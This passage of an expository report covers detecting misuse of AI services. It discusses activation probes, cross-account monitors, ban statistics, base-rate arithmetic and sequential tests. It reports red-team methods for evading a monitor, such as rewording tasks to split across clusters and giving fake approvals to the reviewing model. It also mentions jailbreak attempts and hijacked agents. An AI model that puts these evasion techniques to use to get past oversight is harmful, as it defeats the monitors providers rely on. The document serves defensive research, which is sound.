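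The improvement from 78 to 96 percent shows the value of context, but message order is only one part of that context. To measure the contribution of order, researchers would have to shuffle the earlier messages and see how much the monitor's recall fell.

### Probes inside the model

Running a second language model on every step is slow and expensive. A probe avoids most of this delay and expense by reading activations, the numbers that the answering model already computes internally for each token (a piece of a word). In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, compared with hundreds of billions in Beam.

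The researchers divided conversations into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label the chunks as harmful or harmless. They trained the probe on over a million labeled chunks. Slightly more than half of the training conversations came from deployment, and the rest from simulated attacks and outside suppliers. The probe is therefore one of the few published misuse detectors trained partly on real use, although it learned from conversation content and not from event patterns.

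With a cutoff chosen to flag at most 5 percent of difficult but harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks in the test data. Kimi K3, a large language model working as a text monitor, caught 72.7 percent. The probe flagged 5.4 percent of the harmless test conversations, but only 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source. Text monitors flagged at most 0.09 percent of those sessions. This tenfold difference in the probe's false positive rate shows how much the rate depends on the customers. The probe also performed worse on the deployment data than on the simulated attacks.

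Alfano and colleagues then replayed attacks that an automated attacker had made on Beam. Without the probe, 8.27 percent of attempts succeeded. Only 0.56 percent succeeded without the probe flagging them by the end of Beam's response. But the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe, and for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, at least one successful attempt still went unflagged.

The probe has a memory that it updates with each token, so earlier parts of the conversation affect the score. A version without this memory was about as good at recognizing harmful conversations but worse at locating the harm when both had plenty of training data. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of order, because Beam's activations already reflect the whole conversation so far.

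According to Alfano and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have described comparable probes. Probes are an alternative to mining event sequences, since they can recognize harmful content without any pattern of events. But they could also provide better input for sequence mining, because a provider could record each high probe score as an event and study how these events follow one another over days or across accounts.

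### Combining evidence from several accounts

A monitor that checks only one conversation can't detect a campaign whose parts look harmless in every conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with simulated traffic. In the attack it tested, one model divides a hacking task among agents on separate accounts, and each agent gets only a small, ordinary-looking part. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught about 20 percent of these attacks, but nearly all attacks that split the task within a single conversation.

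Their cross-account monitor handles each new request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model produces an embedding *e*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The program compares *e* with the center *cⱼ* of each existing cluster of requests and chooses the cluster with the largest product *e · cⱼ*. If even the largest product is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster.
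4. If the request scores high, or if its cluster has accumulated enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it.

The program adds up a cluster's *k* highest scores and compares the sum with a threshold to decide whether the cluster has enough evidence. It also requires *k* earlier conversations to exceed a minimum score. Suppose *k* is 3, the threshold is 1.5 and the minimum is 0.4. Three requests from different accounts with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1.6 and trigger a review, even if a standard monitor would ignore each of them.

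The clusters also keep the monitor fast. If a million past conversations fall into 1,000 clusters, the program makes 1,000 comparisons for each new request instead of a million. The language model in the last step reads only a small fraction of the traffic, so about 99 percent of requests took hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

Brown and colleagues hid attacks among harmless conversations, mostly from coding agents and web tasks, and tested both monitors at different settings. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

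| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaign recall | False positive rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Combining accounts clearly helped. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught about 11 percentage points more campaigns at the same false positive rate, or the same share of campaigns with less than half as many false alarms. But it missed a third of the campaigns at the stricter setting. The tests included up to 27,200 harmless conversations, and a false positive rate of 1.47 percent would interrupt about 400 of them. The researchers also report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a large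 service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations per harmful one.

The cross-account monitor also reduced time to detection, which is the number of harmful steps an actor completes before the first flag. Brown and colleagues report a drop from 37.2 steps with a standard monitor to 25.4. They count a missed campaign as flagged at its end, so the drop comes partly from catching more campaigns and partly from catching them sooner. A flag after 25 steps may still come too late if the actor has already copied the data.

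The test results are hard to apply to a real service for two reasons. First, both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and a current model might do better with or without the clusters. Second, the harmful tasks were exercises from public hacking benchmarks, while most of the harmless traffic had nothing to do with security. The false positive rate could be much higher for professional security testers, because their requests would tend to fall into the same clusters as the attacks.

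Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, knowing fully how it worked and able to see its scores and clusters. They made over 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They found that renaming files or rewording a task could spread an attack across several clusters and delay the review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in the clusters for too long and caused false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to compare each request with several related clusters, remove duplicates, and keep only the most suspicious examples as evidence.

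Surprisingly, the monitor in the exercise also caught many ordinary attempts to get around the model's safeguards, because attackers reused variations of the same text across accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, but additional text within one conversation stopped improving detection after a few thousand tokens. When attackers tried to deceive the reviewing model with fake approvals, the monitor still caught them in 528 of 644 sessions (82 percent).

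All of this depends on grouping similar content. The monitor ranks the earlier requests in a cluster by suspicion, not time, and has no rule about the order of steps. Brown and colleagues therefore show that a provider should combine accounts before looking for a campaign, but they don't show that the order of steps would help after that. Their clusters could still help sequence mining by identifying which accounts' events might belong in one sequence.

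### What AI companies have found in real accounts

Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts is the largest published analysis of real misuse. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summaries, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. In total, they recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (*r* = 0.27), which means it accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in risk scores. It was also a weak indicator of skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

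The kind of technique was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (going from one compromised computer to others in the same network) had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some techniques, including stealing stored passwords and logging in to remote machines, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as in the whole group. These results are partly circular, because the scoring system gives high weights to lateral movement and password theft. Still, it makes sense that someone working inside a victim's network is more dangerous than someone only writing malware.

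The claim that chaining attack stages matters more than the number of techniques is the most relevant to event sequences, but it is based only on the espionage case and has no statistical support. The summaries gave the researchers each account's techniques but not their order, so they couldn't compare the sequence of steps in dangerous and less dangerous accounts. Anthropic could make that comparison if it still has the underlying events.

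The study also included no ordinary accounts for comparison, so we can't use it to calculate a false positive rate for any of these signs. Eighty percent of the banned actors had misused Claude Code, but many honest programmers use it too, so its use alone is a weak warning sign. Lateral movement is probably much rarer among honest customers, but nobody has published how many security testers use Claude for it.

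Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing signals for behavior that goes beyond single techniques, such as a model taking a long series of steps without human input or deciding for itself which target to pursue next. They don't say how these signals work or how often they are wrong.

Anthropic also has a system called Clio, which it described in 2024 as a way to study real AI use while preserving privacy. Brown and colleagues cite it as an example of periodically grouping all past conversations by content, which they consider too slow and expensive for stopping attacks as they happen. It could still help investigators find related conversations afterward. Its groups, like those in the monitor that Brown's team built, reflect what people wrote and not the order in which they acted.

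OpenAI regularly publishes cases too. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Some of the evidence in OpenAI's cases came from outside its logs. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating the group after a lead from WhatsApp. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI linked a cluster of accounts to hacking groups that security firms had already described. One of the accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages.

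Google's threat researchers have also published a case in which they inferred misuse from the resulting program and didn't need usage logs. According to Lee, they concluded that AI had written a program for bypassing two-step login because the code contained an invented severity score and textbook-style comments.

Cases like these could be used to check a detector independently, but a provider may have only part of the sequence even when it knows who the actor is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. If an actor plans an operation with one company's model and carries it out with another's, neither company's log contains the whole sequence.

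## Why rare misuse produces mostly false alarms

Recall and the false positive rate describe how a detector treats accounts already known to be part of a misuse campaign or not. A reviewer with a flagged account needs to know how likely it is that the account belongs to a campaign. That probability depends on those two rates and on how rare misuse is.

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Out of *N* accounts, *Nb* are involved in misuse, and the detector flags *Nbr* of them. The remaining *N*(1 − *b*) accounts are harmless, and it flags *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all the flags, and *N* cancels out:

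precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The invented provider has a base rate of 0.5 percent, recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, so precision is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.0199), the same 17 percent as before.

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 1 in 200 means odds of 1 to 199. Dividing the true flags by the false ones gives

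odds after a flag = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *r* / *f*

The odds of misuse after a flag are the odds before it, 1 to 199, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, 80 / 2 = 40. This gives odds of 40 to 199.

For a flag to be right more often than wrong, the likelihood ratio has to exceed the odds against misuse. If 1 account in 200 is involved in misuse, the ratio must be above 199. If 1 account in 10,000 is involved, the ratio must be above 9,999. A detector with 80 percent recall could then flag at most about 1 in 12,500 harmless accounts.

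### Axelsson's argument

The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a disease, and a medical test gives the correct result for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being sick. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to computer break-ins.

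Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with a few dozen users and a million log records a day. It has two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. If every ten records count as one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions.

| False positive rate per event | Recall | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 | 66% |
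| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 2% |

Missing three intrusions in ten lowers precision by only eight percentage points, while a false positive rate of even 1 in 1,000 makes nearly every alarm false. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector's performance more than the ability to recognize intrusions does.

An expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considers the people who respond to the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson found no such experiments in computer security, so this part of the argument relies on an analogy with those other settings.

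The expanded version also compares the requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be real. A few came close to the requirement, including two that learned from sequences of system calls, the same kind of data that Forrest and Hofmeyr used. Axelsson's argument therefore doesn't rule out sequence-based detection, but detectors have come closest to meeting its requirement on programs that do a narrow and repetitive job.

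The weakest part of the argument is its choice of unit, as Axelsson partly acknowledges. An intruder who uses a stolen identity for weeks affects far more than ten records, and a misuse campaign can involve thousands of requests, each of which gives a detector another chance to catch it. However, every request from a harmless customer is also another chance for a false alarm. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requests, an honest account that sends 10,000 requests has an almost 10 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

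### A course motif and a monitor at 1 in 10,000

The speeding motif from the introductory networking course shows how much less useful a pattern is when the event it predicts is rare. In Brinton and colleagues' data, the motif's likelihood ratio of about 1.84 raised the chance of a wrong answer from 25 to about 38 percent.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an AI provider's accounts were involved in misuse. Finding an equally strong pattern in an account would raise the probability of misuse only to about 1 in 5,400, which is too low to be of almost any use to a reviewer.

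Several weak patterns can provide stronger evidence together, because the likelihood ratios of independent patterns multiply. Fifteen patterns of this strength would raise the probability of misuse to 49 percent, and sixteen would raise it to 64 percent. However, real patterns overlap, and a short pattern adds no evidence once a longer one that contains it is present. The same account would also have to show all the patterns. If each occurred independently in only 3.5 percent of misuse accounts, practically no account would show all sixteen.

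A flag from a full monitor is much stronger evidence of misuse than a single motif. The cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues built had a recall of 65.8 percent and a false positive rate of 1.47 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 45. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, a monitor with those rates would flag about 66 harmful conversations and 14,700 harmless ones, so about 1 flag in 224 would be correct. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 2,460 hours to check them all.

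This example only illustrates the scale of the problem, because Brown and colleagues measured recall by campaign and false positives by conversation. They counted a campaign as caught if even one request was refused, so the monitor could flag far fewer than 66 of the 100 harmful conversations and still have the same recall.

The example also supports Axelsson's point about recall. The standard monitor, with 55 percent recall at the same false positive rate, would produce 55 true flags among the same 14,700 false ones, and a reviewer would hardly notice the difference.

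### Why the same detectors look good in tests

The fraud-inspired detector by Yu and colleagues had a precision of 90 percent on a test set in which half of the interactions were attacks. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless interactions, the odds before a flag are 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is simply 90 / 10 = 9. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.09 percent, or 1,111 false flags for every true one. (The figure is approximate, because the researchers scored each interaction at several points, and the scored cases may not divide exactly in half.)

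The table applies the odds formula to this detector, the course motif, the monitor and the invented refusal pattern from the example with 25 accounts.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Precision if half the cases are misuse | Precision at 1 in 200 | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Speeding motif | 1.84 | 65% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| Invented refusal pattern | 8 | 89% | 3.9% | 0.08% |
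| Fraud-inspired detector | 9 | 90% | 4.3% | 0.09% |
| Cross-account monitor | 45 | 98% | 18% | 0.45% |

Some researchers now correct for the rarity of misuse. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 scores because these depend on the share of harmful cases. They limit the false positive rate to reflect how many cases people have time to review, but a 10 percent limit would still allow up to 100,000 false flags in a million conversations.

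*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions, calculates precision for a base rate of 8 percent. It classifies a monitor as informative if it misses at most a quarter of the cases and has a precision of at least 70 percent. A monitor that just meets both conditions has a likelihood ratio of about 27. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, its precision would be 0.27 percent.

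F1 can also hide large differences between detectors. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), language models looked for disloyal employees in the records of a simulated company. Two of the models both had an F1 score of 0.80 for their final verdicts, but their false positive rates were 2.1 percent and 81.3 percent. The first referred three people for further investigation, and the second referred 41.

A detector with a respectable AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One of them had an AUC of 0.88. When 2 percent of the runs were attacks and the threshold was set to catch 80 percent of those attacks, its precision was 7.6 percent, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. If 0.1 percent of the runs were attacks, its precision would be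 0.4 percent.

In the mixture behind these figures, 27 percent of the harmless runs were difficult look-alikes. At a 2 percent attack rate, precision rose to 11.7 percent when all the harmless runs were ordinary and fell to 3.9 percent when all were look-alikes. An AI provider testing a detector of network intruders would see a similar drop if it replaced the recipes and holiday plans in its harmless test data with the work of hired security testers.

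### What is known about real base rates

The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, because no AI company has published the share of its accounts or conversations that belong to misuse campaigns. The closest public numbers are ban counts. The table uses Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), last updated in July, the January 2026 and 2025 editions, and an earlier version called *Platform Security* (2025).

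| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

We can't turn these counts into a base rate because the pages don't give the total number of accounts. Many bans also have nothing to do with misuse campaigns. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company may ban users for creating an account in an unsupported country or breaking the terms of service. One person can also lose many accounts, and the counts leave out every campaign that Anthropic missed. Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but this could reflect more users, more automated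 sign-ups or stricter enforcement as easily as more misuse.

Guru and colleagues' study of malicious cyber activity covers 832 accounts from a year in which Anthropic banned well over a million. The study left out some cases, so the true number of such accounts must be higher, but most bans probably involve something simpler than an organized intrusion.

Successful appeals are no better as a measure of false positives. In the first half of 2026, the owners of about 96 percent of banned accounts did not appeal. Some were presumably guilty, but others may have been innocent and given up or opened an account elsewhere. If 11 percent of all bans were mistaken, as the appeals might suggest, 1.2 million accounts were wrongly banned. Innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share may be much lower. On the other hand, the company could have rejected some valid appeals.

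OpenAI's European figures have different problems. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts actions rather than users, so removing a piece of content and closing the account that produced it counts as two actions. OpenAI also includes warnings under suspensions and cautions that the data may not be comparable between services or periods.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) screened chat logs with a word list and a moderation program, and at least one of them flagged something in 6.8 percent of conversations. The word list flagged 0.43 percent of user messages as attempts to override a model's safeguards. After correcting for errors, the estimate was 0.35 percent, or about 1 message in 290. Only 1.3 percent of the word list's flags for hate speech were correct.

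One message in 290 is far more than 1 in 10,000, but the two rates measure different things. Many people try to get around safeguards out of curiosity and never start a campaign, and a careful intruder may send thousands of requests that no word list would flag.

A provider could estimate the base rate by investigating randomly chosen accounts, but it would need a very large sample. If reviewers examined 30,000 accounts and found no campaign, they could say with 95 percent confidence only that the base rate was below about 1 in 10,000. They would also have difficulty recognizing a campaign if its other accounts were outside the sample.

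### Flagging groups of accounts

A provider can raise precision by judging groups of accounts together, since a group offers more evidence than any single account in it, but the measured gains so far are modest. In Brown and colleagues' test with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, combining accounts raised the likelihood ratio by about a fifth at the stricter setting and roughly doubled it at the looser one. Both gains are well short of what a base rate of 1 in 10,000 requires.

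Testing the whole customer base at once has a larger effect on the proportion of alarms that are false. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies attempts to copy an AI model by collecting its answers through many accounts. Its detectors check once a week whether the accounts as a whole show signs of coordination. In a population of 10,000 accounts with 50 colluders, the best detector caught every campaign of one type, another caught 3 percent, and a third caught none.

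A weekly test with a false positive rate of 2 percent would raise only about one false alarm a year. However, the result for 10,000 accounts relies on a threshold chosen with knowledge that a provider would lack. None of the thresholds that the researchers could have used in practice kept false alarms to 1 percent in populations of that size. An alarm also doesn't identify all the accounts involved, so investigators would still have to find 50 among 10,000. Harmless software that sends a model large batches of test questions can also set off the alarm.

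### Adding a second stage

A second detector can recheck whatever the first one flags. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing network defenses, explains that the likelihood ratios of two stages multiply if their errors are independent. Suppose a second stage passes 90 percent of the monitor's true flags and 1 percent of its false ones. In a million conversations, it would keep about 59 of the 66 true flags and 147 of the 14,700 false ones, raising precision from 0.45 percent to 29 percent. However, it would also discard about seven harmful conversations that the monitor had flagged.

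The second stage could be a language model, which can read 15,000 flagged conversations without the fatigue or loss of trust in the alarm that affects human reviewers. This removes part of the human limit that worried Axelsson. But if both stages use the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* describes two prompts to the same model as "one detector with extra latency". If the second stage repeated the first one's mistake in one case out of ten, about 1,600 false flags would survive instead of 147, and precision would be under 4 percent.

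Event patterns may therefore be useful even if they are weak. A text classifier and a program that analyzes the order and timing of events use different information, so their errors may overlap less than those of two language models. Nobody appears to have measured this overlap on AI service logs.

### Ranking cases for reviewers

A provider can sort flags by score and have people review the highest first. Suppose reviewers have time for 200 of the 14,764 flags. If they chose at random, they would find about one harmful conversation. If harmful conversations were 20 times as common among the highest-scoring 200 as among all the flags, they would find about 18. The other 48 harmful conversations would go unread, so reviewing only the top flags raises precision but lowers recall. Ranking also works only if the detector separates harmful from harmless conversations well among the highest scores,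 which a high AUC doesn't guarantee.

How much precision a provider needs depends on what it does with a flag. If *p* is the precision, acting on a flag is worthwhile when

*p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × cost to an innocent customer

At a precision of 0.45 percent, acting on alerts is justified only if the harm prevented by a correct alert is more than 223 times the harm done by a false one. A short check by a reviewer could meet that condition if it prevents a break-in at a hospital, but suspending 223 innocent customers to stop one harmful conversation usually could not. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns fraud by impersonation, similarly argues that more false alarms can be acceptable when the response is to phone a customer back before a large transfer than when it is to block routine calls.

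### Restricting the method to higher-risk traffic

The same paper recommends limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. In its example, a defense stops 90 percent of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1 percent of harmless interactions. When 1 interaction in 100 is an attack, its precision (the share of interrupted interactions that are attacks) is 47.6 percent. With 1 attack in 1,000, its precision would be about 8 percent.

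An AI provider might run its sequence detector only on conversations in which an agent scans a network. Suppose these make up 10,000 of the million conversations and include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The base rate would then be 0.8 percent instead of 0.01 percent. If the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would produce about 53 true flags and 146 false ones, a precision of 27 percent.

The error rates probably would not stay the same, since most people who scan networks with an agent are security testers or administrators, and their work resembles an attack. A false positive rate of 10 percent would produce 992 false flags and reduce precision to 5 percent, which is still 11 times the precision of checking everything. The provider would have to find the remaining 20 harmful conversations some other way, and nearly all of its false flags would fall on people doing legitimate security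 work.

### Who bears the false flags

An average false positive rate can hide how heavily false alarms fall on one group. For example, 100 of 10,000 harmless accounts might belong to security researchers. A detector that flags 30 percent of the researchers and 0.2 percent of everyone else has an overall false positive rate of only 0.5 percent, but 30 of its roughly 50 false flags fall on the researchers, who make up 1 percent of the accounts.

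Filters that judge single questions can wrongly flag technical questions far more often than simpler ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop users from getting dangerous information out of its models. They wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of questions from a general chemistry exam but 26 percent from a much harder set written by specialists. A chemist who asked 20 questions like those in the second set would be wrongly flagged about five times. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so current ones may do better.

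If a flag leads only to a review, the customer still loses some privacy, since a stranger may read the conversation. A suspension can stop someone's work. If the account belongs to a company whose product relies on the model, suspending it can also cut off thousands of people who have never dealt with the AI provider.

Mistakes can affect many accounts at once. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notice, reports that the company restored the accounts of users it had wrongly suspended on June 5, 2026, less than three hours after it began investigating. The notice doesn't give the cause, so we can't attribute the suspensions to a misuse detector.

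Correcting an individual mistake can be harder. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) complained of losing an account and said an automated process had rejected an immediate appeal. A support representative replied that the ban came a day before a mass suspension and that a specialized team had reviewed the case manually. Outsiders can't tell whether the ban was justified. But the representative said support staff could not reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review, so an innocent person in the same position would have no further recourse.

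A provider that restricts accounts based on event patterns should therefore measure false positives separately for legitimate customers whose activity looks most like misuse, such as security testers, virologists and people who study refusals. It would have to recruit some of them for the test, because a random sample of 10,000 ordinary accounts might include only a few.

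## How early a flag can come

A detector that waits for more events before raising a flag will be right more often, but the campaign continues in the meantime. We can measure how early a flag comes by the number of events before it, the number of harmful steps the actor has completed, or the time left to respond.

These measures can give different results for the same flag. Suppose an intruder's agent sends 200 harmless-looking requests about a network and begins copying files with request 201. A flag at request 203 is late by the count of events but early by the count of harmful steps, because the agent has completed only three. At three requests a second, the copying could be over within half a minute, so the flag would help only if software acted on it automatically.

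Studies of early detection often report only how much of a sequence the detector needed. *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* (Wu, Der and Keogh, 2021) criticizes a study whose program recognized abnormal heartbeats from the first 64 percent of the beat. A beat lasts about half a second, so a doctor would get the alert 0.18 seconds sooner than if the program had waited for the whole beat.

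### Why the start of a pattern can mislead

A mining program finds patterns in complete sequences, but an early detector has to work with incomplete ones. Wu and colleagues compare the detector to a program that listens for the word "cat" and reacts to its first sounds. It would also mistakenly react to "cattle" and "catechism", before hearing the rest of the word.

In an AI log, the steps of an attack might be scanning a network, trying passwords, copying data and deleting the traces. Suppose all four steps appear in 60 percent of intruders' accounts and 0.1 percent of other programmers' accounts, a likelihood ratio of 600. Shortening a pattern can never reduce the number of harmless accounts that match it. The first two steps might appear in 80 percent of intruders' accounts and 8 percent of the others, because administrators and security testers also scan networks and try passwords. A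 flag after two steps would then have a likelihood ratio of only 10.

The criticism by Wu and colleagues applies to programs that try to recognize a shape from its first part. They do not object to counting how often a complete behavior has occurred. A provider may therefore do better with short patterns that finish early in a campaign, such as a refusal, a reworded request and another refusal, than with the first half of a long pattern.

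### Training on partial sequences

A provider can also train its detector on partial sequences like those it will see in use. Researchers who predict the outcome of business processes do this by cutting each recorded case into prefixes (its first event, its first two events, and so on). *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (2017) explains that this makes the training data comparable to cases still in progress. A detector trained this way on AI logs would learn, for example, what intruders' accounts look like after ten events and how many harmless accounts look the same at that point.

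A detector trained on every prefix would learn mostly from the busiest accounts, because an account with 10,000 events would supply 9,999 incomplete prefixes and an account with five events would supply only four. Some researchers use only the first 20 or so events of each case, and others keep only prefixes of certain lengths, such as 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 events. A misuse campaign may show nothing unusual in its first 20 events, so lengths that double each time (10, 20, 40 and so on) might suit AI service accounts better.

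The analyst must also calculate every input using only the events logged before the decision. Wu and colleagues tested six early detectors on hand-movement recordings from a public archive, each rescaled using the complete recording. Accuracy was 87 to 95 percent on this data but fell to 59 to 71 percent after a small shift in the recordings, which the rescaling would normally have removed. The equivalent mistake in an AI log would be to give the detector an account's refusal rate for the whole month when it has to decide on the second day.

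*TEASER* (2019) describes a method without this flaw. It rescales each prefix separately, trains one classifier for each prefix length, and uses a second model to check whether each answer is reliable enough to accept. But when Wu and colleagues placed the hand movements between long stretches of random data, the method raised thousands of false alarms for every correct one. It had learned to tell two movements apart but not to recognize data that contained neither. To avoid the same problem, an AI provider would need training prefixes from many kinds of ordinary accounts.

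*Approaches and Applications of Early Classification of Time Series* (2020) reviews some methods that learn a minimum prefix length and classify a sequence once it reaches that length. A more flexible rule would allow a flag after three events if they are very suspicious, but require a hundred if they are not.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a rule, now called the sequential probability ratio test, and described it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each event, a program divides the event's probability in misuse by its probability in ordinary use and adds the natural logarithm of this ratio to a running total, measured in nats. At a total of 1 nat, the events so far are about 2.7 times as likely in misuse as in ordinary use.

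Suppose a model refuses 11 percent of requests in misuse campaigns and 2 percent in ordinary use. Each refusal adds ln(11/2) = 1.70 nats to the log-likelihood ratio for misuse, and each answered request subtracts ln(98/89) = 0.096. During a misuse campaign, the ratio rises by about 0.1 nats per request on average.

The program flags the account if the total reaches an upper threshold, clears it if the total falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for the next event. For a recall of *r* and a false positive rate of *f*, the thresholds are approximately

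flag at ln(*r* / *f*)

clear at ln((1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*))

If the program flags an account only when its events are at least *A* times as likely in misuse as in ordinary use, then adding up the probabilities of all sequences that lead to a flag shows that *r* is at least *A* × *f*. The upper threshold *A* can therefore be at most *r* / *f*.

With a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the thresholds are 4.38 and −1.60. Three refusals among an account's first ten requests would be enough to flag it, and 17 answered requests at the start would clear it.

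If the total rises by an average of *d* nats per event in misuse, the average number of events before a decision is the average final total divided by *d*:

(*r* × ln(*r* / *f*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*))) / *d*

For *d* = 0.1, this is (0.8 × 4.38 − 0.2 × 1.60) / 0.1, or about 32 events. The table keeps recall at 80 percent and assumes that 1 account in 10,000 is involved in misuse.

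| False positive rate | Upper threshold (nats) | Average events in misuse | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 4.38 | 32 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 6.68 | 50 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 8.99 | 69 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 11.29 | 87 | 89% |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms requires about 18 more events on average. Rare misuse makes flags unreliable, so a provider that wants most of them to be right has to let each campaign run longer. The averages include the fifth of campaigns that the test wrongly clears, usually early. If each event adds only a little evidence, the test takes about 36 events to flag the rest at the 1 percent rate and 105 at the 0.001 percent rate.

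Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, so a better stopping rule would not remove this delay. Their proof assumes known probabilities, but a provider could only estimate them from the misuse it has caught.

The simple calculation also treats events as independent, but a reworded request is far more likely just after a refusal, so counting both at full value would exaggerate the evidence. The analyst can correct this by using the probability of each event given the events before it, which also lets the order of events count as evidence.

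A cleared account can turn to misuse later, so a provider would have to restart the test. After 100 tests at a false positive rate of 1 percent, an honest account would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag, compared with 0.1 percent at the strictest rate in the table.

### A sequential test that needed four steps

In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) applied Wald's test to port scanning, in which an attacker tries many addresses on a network to find vulnerable machines. They measured detection speed by the number of addresses tried, so a scanner could not look harmless just by working slowly.

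Scanners have to guess which addresses are in use, so most of their connection attempts fail. Jung and colleagues assumed that 20 percent of a scanner's attempts succeed, compared with 80 percent of a harmless visitor's. Each attempt by a scanner then provides 0.83 nats of evidence on average, about eight times as much as an event in the example above. For a recall of 99 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the formula gives an average of 5.4 attempts before a decision. If 40 percent of the scanner's attempts succeeded, the average would be 11.8.

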